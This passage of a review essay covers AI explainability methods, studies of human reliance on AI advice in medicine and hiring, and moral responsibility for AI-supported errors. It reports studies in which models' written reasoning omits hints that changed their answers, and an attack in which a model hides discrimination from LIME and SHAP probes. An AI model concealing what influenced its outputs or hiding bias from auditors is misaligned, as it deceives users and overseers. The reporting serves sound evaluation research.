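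The theorem allows for success in special cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that in a linear model, a SHAP score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the distance of its value from the average. The direction of the effect is therefore easy to recover. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which answers the applicant's question directly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also presents cases in which exactly computed Shapley values are zero for a feature that matters to a prediction and nonzero for one that does not.

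*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies more on income, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is unfaithful to one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change between runs, which makes it unstable. The only other option is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

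In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. A bank that retrained its model on the same data, changing only the random starting point, could therefore give a customer a different main reason for a refusal. Averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models cuts such reversals to below 1%, though some features are then reported as tied. However, the average describes the models as a group, and only one of them produced the customer's refusal.

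### Tests on real models

Most of the best-known tests of explanation methods date from 2018 to 2022, when researchers worked mainly with image classifiers and tables of data. The tests remain relevant because LIME, SHAP and heat maps are still in use, though later work has answered some of the tests.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether six explanation methods agree about the same output, using models trained on four datasets. Even on a dataset with only seven features, from a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP produced rankings with a correlation of about 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and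 another gradient method, which work pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But the people who use them have no settled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either fell back on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree on them. That would spare users the conflict, but the explanations could still be wrong when the methods agree.

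A heat map meant to explain an image network's output may depend very little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing what trained networks had learned with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of it was left. A map that explains the network should then change completely. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. A second test compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the labels had been shuffled.

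The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. A radiologist could not discover this by looking at the map, because it would still trace the anatomy neatly.

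*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that only one object in the image determined the label. The test therefore can't certify a method for every use, and a hospital would want results for its own kind of scan. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT, an image model designed to be interpretable, whose maps do change when its designers randomise the model.

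A developer can also manipulate explanations. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to exploit this. As Kumar and colleagues describe the attack, the model discriminates on a protected feature, such as race, in real cases but not on the artificial inputs. The explanation then makes the model look fair. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Users have no practical way to detect such a model from its explanations, but an outside auditor could compare its decisions on real cases.

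### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Prose is the easiest kind of explanation for users to understand. Suppose a system drafts a radiologist's report and adds that a bright strip on the scan is crescent-shaped and follows the inside of the skull, as a subdural bleed would. This reasoning is medically sound, but the system may have taken its finding from the referral note, which also mentions a suspected bleed. The radiologist would then mistake the emergency doctor's repeated suspicion for a second opinion on the images.

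In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of omission by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026) by Young, who repeated the test on a larger scale.

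Young gave 12 models whose developers publish the trained weights 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a claim that the model had chosen a certain answer before. In 10,276 cases, the answer changed to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

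The rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning also varied by type. It was 79.4% for hints from illicit access to the answer key, but only 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. In a hospital, the influences to worry about are probably ordinary ones, such as a colleague's opinion in the referral or an earlier report in the patient's file.

These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same responses with a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. The ranking of individual models is therefore unreliable, but every model left out some of the influences on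 its answers.

Many models produce a long reasoning text and then a short answer, and many products show mainly the answer, so users may miss most of what the reasoning text reveals. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with hints count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of a large computation. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test, such as deleting the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of this reasoning passed another test. They also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16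 attempts mentioned the hint reached about 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. With hints in the metadata, more attempts made little difference.

Their objection shows that written reasoning often contributes to the answer, even when it leaves out a hint. This is less reassuring for the radiologist, because she reads one draft, not 16. If that draft leaves out the referral note, she does not know that its finding is not independent evidence.

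One way to test a model's explanation is to change whatever it gave as its reason and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to language models that decide whether patients may join clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record to remove the stated obstacles and asked again. Depending on the system, the decision flipped in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who audited a sample found about 80% of the edits valid, so invalid edits account for some of the failures. But even if every flip came from a valid edit, the best system would have changed its decision in only about 81% of the validly edited cases. In the rest, the stated reasons were either not the real ones or not all of them. *Position* (2026), which argues for making language models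 more self-consistent, describes a similar test and suggests training models on it.

Other work examines how much a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps look to a judge with how much they actually affect the answer. It also cites a finding that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer, and links the steps' influence to task difficulty. This suggests caution with easy cases, where a model might reach its answer without the steps it writes down.

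Training can improve scores on these tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. Training can also change the reasons models give. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained three models on examples of norm-breaking behaviour and found that their justifications became more self-interested, and that a deployer's standing instructions could suppress or bring out this pattern. They argue that auditors can use written reasons, even unfaithful ones, to see which values training has instilled. This does not help a user who has to decide about one output rather than compare thousands.

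### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on its written reasoning. The logit lens translates the network's intermediate states into words. Zaman and Srivastava used it to trace concepts related to a hint through the layers of models whose written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They also measured how much of the hint's effect on the answer passed through that reasoning. Another technique is to make a model unlearn a single reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) aims to detect unfaithful reasoning by putting a model's computation into words.

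An ordinary user cannot apply these techniques, because they require expertise to interpret the results and access to the model's weights, which the makers of most commercial systems withhold. A developer could build such a detector into its product and have it warn the radiologist when the referral note seems to have influenced a finding. She would then be relying on another output with its own error rate, and would need evidence that the warnings were accurate. Even a perfect detector would only identify the source of the finding, and she would still have to determine whether the patient was bleeding.

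### Systems with checkable reasoning

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explaining opaque models after the fact is the wrong approach for important decisions. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarises her argument that such explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and no formal guarantee of accountability. The alternative is to use a model that people can follow from the start. A bank could realistically do this for a loan decision based on 20 features, and could then give customers the actual reasons for a refusal. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate, so the bank should measure how much accuracy it would lose, which may range from very little to a lot depending on the dataset.

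There are fewer options for free text and images, because a small decision tree cannot process a patient's file. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network to draw the conclusion. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how facts bear on one another, with probabilities attached. Someone refused a benefit could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli says its least certain part is translating language into the network's variables.

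VERDICT, which the clinical-trial researchers built in 2026, divides the work in a similar way. A language model translates the trial's entry rules and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of such statements can all be true together, then decides whether the patient is eligible.

Suppose a trial accepts only adults with normal kidney function who take no blood thinner. A patient's record shows that she is 72 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but does not mention her kidneys. VERDICT rejects her and traces the rejection to the rule about blood thinners and the line in her record about warfarin, both of which the doctor can check within a minute. It also lists normal kidney function as an assumption and reports that stopping warfarin would reverse the decision.

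VERDICT gained this without losing accuracy. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, it decided 90.2% of 552 cases correctly, against 87.9% for the best purely language-based system. However, a panel of GPT-5 judges supplied the answers counted as correct. On 363 cases with official human judgements, VERDICT reached 83.8% with GPT-5-mini. One clinician compared its explanations with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each. In the first comparison, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 13 cases and the other system's in none. In the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases and the other system's in three. The sample is small, and a preference for an explanation does not show that doctors would make better decisions with it.

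The solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the logical statements. If the language model misses warfarin in the record, the solver will use valid logic but reach a wrong answer. Of the 59 disagreements with the human judgements, the researchers traced 10 to misread text and 31 to different ways of treating missing information. A reader can find such errors because VERDICT lists its assumptions and links its rules to the source text. The test records were synthetic and tidier than real hospital files, so misreadings are likely to be more common in practice.

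The approach suits decisions that apply stated rules to recorded facts, such as eligibility for a trial, a benefit or an insurance payment. It does not work for deciding whether a bright strip on a scan is blood, because nobody can write down rules that settle this from the pixels. A system can outline the suspected bleed to show where its evidence is, but the outline does not explain why the system drew it.

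### Influence, correctness and justification

People who ask for an explanation of an AI output may want to know what influenced it, whether it is correct, or whether it is justified, meaning that good reasons support it. These questions can have different answers. Bilodeau and colleagues mention the possibility that a model predicts disease from a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the system flags a bleed because the scan carries the trauma unit's watermark. A perfectly faithful heat map would reveal this influence by highlighting the watermark. If the patient does have a bleed, the output is correct but not justified, because a watermark is not evidence of blood inside this patient's skull. A judgement can also be justified but incorrect, as when the radiologist had good reasons to dismiss the bright strip but was mistaken.

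Attribution methods and counterfactuals can show which inputs influenced an output, within the limits that the tests and theorems have shown. The radiologist still needs an independent test or a track record to learn whether the output is correct, and a standard, such as a clinical guideline, to judge whether it is justified. Leonelli objects that post-hoc methods show which inputs influenced a prediction but not whether it is consistent with expert knowledge or defensible by any explicit standard. VERDICT does supply a justification, but only relative to the rules and facts that the language model has encoded.

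Knowing what influenced the output sometimes helps with the other questions. If the heat map highlights the watermark, the radiologist has good reason to disregard the flag. If it highlights the bright strip, she learns much less, because she had already seen the strip and needs to know whether it is blood.

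## How well people decide with AI advice and explanations

An explanation that does not settle whether the bright strip is blood could still improve the radiologist's decision, for instance by making her look again, but it could also make her more confident in a wrong flag. To test this, researchers compare people's decisions with and without AI advice, and with and without explanations, on cases where the researchers know the right answer.

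### Measuring reliance

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), by Schemmer and colleagues, points out a flaw in measuring this by how often a user's final decision agrees with right advice and departs from wrong advice. If a radiologist and the system both see a bleed, her decision agrees with the advice even if she ignored it.

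Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two steps. The user records her own judgement, sees the advice, and then records a final judgement. Only the cases where her first judgement and the advice differ count, and they yield two rates:

- **Adopting right advice:** of the cases where she was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched.
- **Resisting wrong advice:** of the cases where she was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

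A low first rate means under-reliance, and a low second rate means over-reliance.

Because of these rates, a more accurate system does not necessarily lead to more accurate decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose radiologists judge 80% of scans correctly on their own, and their errors are unrelated to those of two AI systems. System A is right 80% of the time and outlines the suspected bleed. System B is right 90% of the time but only flags the scan, so it is harder for the radiologists to tell whether its advice is right.

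| Per 1,000 scans | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and system both right at first | 640 | 720 |
| Radiologist wrong, system right | 160 | 180 |
| – she switches to the right answer | 120 (75%) | 90 (50%) |
| Radiologist right, system wrong | 160 | 80 |
| – she keeps the right answer | 144 (90%) | 56 (70%) |
| Both wrong | 40 | 20 |
| **Final decisions that are right** | **904** | **866** |

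System B is ten percentage points more accurate than system A, but decisions made with it are almost four points less accurate. A user improves on a system only if she rejects wrong advice more times than she rejects right advice. With system A, she correctly rejects the advice 144 times and wrongly rejects it 40 times. With system B, she correctly rejects it 56 times and wrongly rejects it 90 times, so she would do better to accept all its advice.

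### Rejecting good advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's prediction, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the prediction, according to LIME.

The original paper does not support Buijsman's use of this experiment as evidence that people ignore a system much more accurate than they are. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time. A participant who followed all of it would have scored 50%. Without explanations, participants' accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

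Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's advice 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that they could hardly tell the difference. Explanations that highlighted words raised the adoption of right advice to 38.9%, a borderline significant change, while the adoption of wrong advice stayed about the same, at 30.5%. People do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants had little basis for judging the advice.

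Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides clearer evidence of under-reliance, from an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter looked through 44 job applications for candidates with strong maths skills. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI or one of three systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was.

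| System | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters in the last group had read that their system was correct more than 99% of the time. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake.

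### Accepting bad advice

Dell'Acqua's experiment is better known as evidence of over-reliance. His paper reports that recruiters with the 85%-accurate system did worse than those with the 75%-accurate one because the better system made them careless. The data support only part of this. Recruiters with the better system spent much less time on each application, but the difference in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). A second measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each answer showed a larger, borderline significant gap.

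Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that recruiters with the 85% system would have gained about 11 points by simply following it, so by that measure they relied on it too little. He also notes that the instructions described the better system more favorably, which may explain some of the difference in effort.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives much stronger evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for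 moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These rates do not carry over directly to a hospital, where a system would rarely be wrong on 30% of scans. But the experiment shows that people who can do a task well can fail at it when a system they trust suggests a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, which is when their own check is least likely to protect the patient.

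### What explanations change

A large trial published in the medical journal JAMA tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. For some patients they had no AI, for some a standard model, and for others a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

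| Model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. The heat maps did reveal the fault, but the average benefit to clinicians was small, at an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), though a modest improvement is possible. Highlighted bone on a chest X-ray may also be harder to recognise as a warning sign than a highlighted watermark.

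Heat maps add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of this research, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor a displayed confidence level made a significant difference.

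The result depended on whether the person or the system was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. The AI was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. This supports Bainbridge's worry about the human monitor, because the people who most need a better system are also the least able to correct it.

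Explanations can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people adopted right advice more often when explanations contained examples than when they were based on features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that feature-based explanations rarely produce appropriate reliance, and that in many studies explanations made reliance less appropriate.

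Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), propose a reason for such mixed results. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model manipulated to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

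Participants who saw explanations found the model more transparent, and this had two opposing effects on harmful switches in the statistical analysis. Perceived transparency directly reduced them (−0.26). But people who found the model transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches (+0.43 together). The net effect was an increase of 0.17. If this is right, an explanation can lead users to check less because they feel the decision is no longer entirely theirs.

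The evidence for this causal chain is weaker than the experimental design suggests. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task. Participants may have rated the model more favourably because they had often followed it. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 200.

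### Professionals using language models

In a 2024 randomised trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. Physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but access to it barely improved physicians' scores.

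Radiologists benefited more from AI advice in the experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The 101 US radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from text and images. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

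Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their other results cast doubt on this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where the model was equally accurate in every format. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (25% to 31%).

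Two other studies found that written explanations do little to expose wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm, although the estimates are very imprecise. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations did not help participants catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% of the time without them.

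Most of this evidence comes from systems weaker than current ones. Vaccaro and colleagues' data end in mid-2023, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The accuracy figures are out of date, both for the systems and for people using them. The findings about behaviour probably carry over better, because they depend on how people treat advice, and recent studies broadly agree with the old ones. The losses Vaccaro and colleagues found when the system was better than the person should matter more now, because systems outperform people on more tasks.

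The rates at which users catch errors are harder to transfer from experiments to practice. Experimenters plant many errors to measure the response, whereas a good system makes few. If people become less attentive when errors are rare, the experiments overstate how many they would catch in practice. The experiments may also understate it, because a radiologist at work can consult earlier scans and colleagues, which participants usually cannot. How people receive the advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials use written cases, while the system it describes made suggestions during a live conversation with the patient. The paper also reports a sign of over-reliance.

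### Remedies and their cost in time

The two-step procedure for measuring reliance, in which people answer alone before seeing the advice, can also reduce over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who first did the task alone were less likely to accept wrong advice. They add that people can become anchored to their first answer, which may be why their own participants adopted so little of the right advice. The procedure therefore suits tasks where accepting a false output does more harm than rejecting a true one. It also gives up any time the system would have saved. In the GPT-4 trial, the physicians without the model needed 565 seconds per case, and comparing their answer with the model's would have added to that time.

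**Forced justification.** Matschak and colleagues propose requiring users to explain why they changed their answer to match the system's, but they did not test this. They draw on psychological research finding that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgement. Writing a sentence or two for each switch would take perhaps a minute, though users might soon resort to stock phrases.

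A related experiment suggests that pressure alone doesn't reliably improve how people use AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people received bonuses for right answers, lost pay for wrong ones, or received bonuses under a time limit. Pressure made their reliance on the AI more appropriate in some conditions and less appropriate in others. The threat of blame or liability is also pressure, so it may not make users better at checking.

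**Displayed uncertainty.** A system can show its average accuracy, its confidence in the current case, or both. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a combination of the two for physicians, with colour-coded confidence signals. Such signals take only seconds to read, but the evidence for them is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displayed confidence. Average accuracy also had only a small influence in a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes. Participants who had read that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had read that it was 60% accurate. A confidence signal for each case could be more useful, but only if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

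He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested training in the form of a debugging exercise meant to teach users where a model goes wrong. In an experiment with 234 people, it improved neither their estimates of the model's performance nor their reliance on it. There is less evidence about training for professionals. Two randomised trials in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included only physicians who had AI training, so they cannot show whether the training helped. The first varied access to a model, and the second varied whether the model's recommendations contained errors. Training takes hours at the start but adds no time to each case.

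**Selective referral.** A hospital's system could classify scans when its confidence score is high and refer the rest to a radiologist, as the accounting software does with doubtful invoices. Suppose 80% of scans get a high score, and the system is right on 95% of those and 60% of the others. Alone, it gets 88% of all scans right. If radiologists read only the referred scans and are right on 80% of them, overall accuracy rises to 92%, and they read a fifth as many scans as they would if they read them all. But if they find the same scans difficult and are also right on only 60% of them, overall accuracy stays at 88%.

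Referral is the only one of the five remedies that saves time, but few researchers have tested it. Vaccaro and colleagues found three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average the combination did better than either alone, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The AI was more accurate overall, at 84.7% against 80.8% for individual physicians, so here too the gain depends on whether physicians do better on the images that are difficult for the AI. Referral also makes it clear who has looked at what. In the example, the system would misread 4% of all scans without any radiologist having seen them, but the radiologist's signature would not imply that she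 had checked them.

### How often a careful user would catch the error

Whether the radiologist deserves blame for missing an error depends partly on how often a careful colleague would have caught it with the same images, time and advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rejected about 70% to 75% of wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave one diagnosis, with or without its reasoning. When it listed five diagnoses, they rejected a wrong first choice only 20% to 37% of the time. So the chance of catching an error can depend heavily on the format of the output, which the developer or the hospital usually chooses.

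These figures are also averages over all participants, including careless ones, so careful users probably do better. But care does not seem to be enough, since even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. To measure the rate for its own system, a hospital could mix test scans whose drafts contain known errors into the worklist and record how many of those errors its radiologists catch.

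The result would determine how much we can infer about a person from an error they missed. Suppose a careless radiologist, who signs without looking, misses every error. If careful radiologists miss half of them, a miss only doubles the odds that the radiologist was careless, but if they miss one in fifty, it multiplies those odds by 50.

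## Whether anyone is morally responsible for an error nobody could check

If a missed error is only weak evidence of carelessness, somebody other than the user may be to blame, or perhaps nobody is. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have followed his own judgement, which was right.

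### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. As Lang and colleagues reconstruct it, his argument concerns systems that improve themselves while in use, which people may be unable to control or predict. Applied to an AI-supported decision, the argument has these steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control and knowledge to prevent it, or lacked them through their own fault.
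2. The user could not have known that this output was wrong.
3. The developer could not have known it either.
4. Nobody else had more control or knowledge than these two.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

The first premise is a general moral principle that most traditional accounts of responsibility accept. The other premises are factual claims that may be true of one error and false of another, so the argument can't show that AI-supported decisions always leave a responsibility gap.

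Its conclusion also concerns only blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps, including a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, and accountability gaps, where nobody can properly explain what happened. Either kind can exist without the other. The radiologist may not deserve blame for deferring, but he can explain exactly why he did. At the German bank, the consultants could not explain the tool's refusals to customers, but the managers who installed it might still deserve blame for that.

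Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons to worry about a culpability gap. Their example is a hiring system that ranks an applicant called April last because she is a Black woman. A manager who expects blame for a discriminatory decision has an incentive to be careful, and that incentive disappears if nobody can be at fault. The second reason is justice. Someone hurt in a natural disaster has nobody to resent, but people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, so she can reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and make amends. Baum and colleagues would still tolerate a gap in some cases, such as when the stakes are very low.

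### Choosing to rely on a system

A user who cannot inspect an AI system may still be able to choose whether to rely on it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task to an AI system remains responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues illustrate his view with hospital staff who use software to allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery. On this view, the staff are as responsible for the allocation as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

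But the staff know what a lottery does, and they accept in advance that any patient may lose. The radiologist was trying to get the right diagnosis and chose the adviser more likely to have it. He is responsible for deferring, but that may not make him responsible for missing the cancer. Baum and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a woman who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution, because she could not have known she was causing it.

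The choice to rely on a system may also belong to someone else. If the hospital leaves the radiologist no time to open the images, its managers have largely made that choice for her. Blaming her alone would put her in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

### When ignorance is no excuse

People can also be at fault for not knowing something. The radiologist who signs a draft without reading it does not know about the bleed, but if she had time to look and would have seen it, her ignorance is her own fault. The same applies to the lawyers who filed invented citations. Philosophers call this indirect responsibility, meaning that people are to blame for a harm because they are to blame for the ignorance that led to it.

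Ignorance is culpable in this way only if the person could have checked and could reasonably have been expected to do so. With the cost figures used earlier, checking was not worthwhile at an error rate of 0.5%. A radiologist who sensibly checks only doubtful scans could miss an error she had the means to find, without being at fault.

Lang and colleagues' radiologist case is a less clear example of a responsibility gap than it first appears. The radiologist could not inspect the system's reasoning, but he could have ordered a biopsy, which would have tested the diagnosis independently. Whether he should have depends on the risks of the biopsy and on how likely cancer still was, given his disagreement with the system. If a competent radiologist would have ordered one, he is to blame in the ordinary way.

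A prognosis, such as a 10% risk that a bleed will grow, fits the argument better because no test on the day can show it is wrong. A doctor who relies on such a figure and has good evidence that the system's forecasts are usually accurate has not neglected any check.

### What developers can foresee

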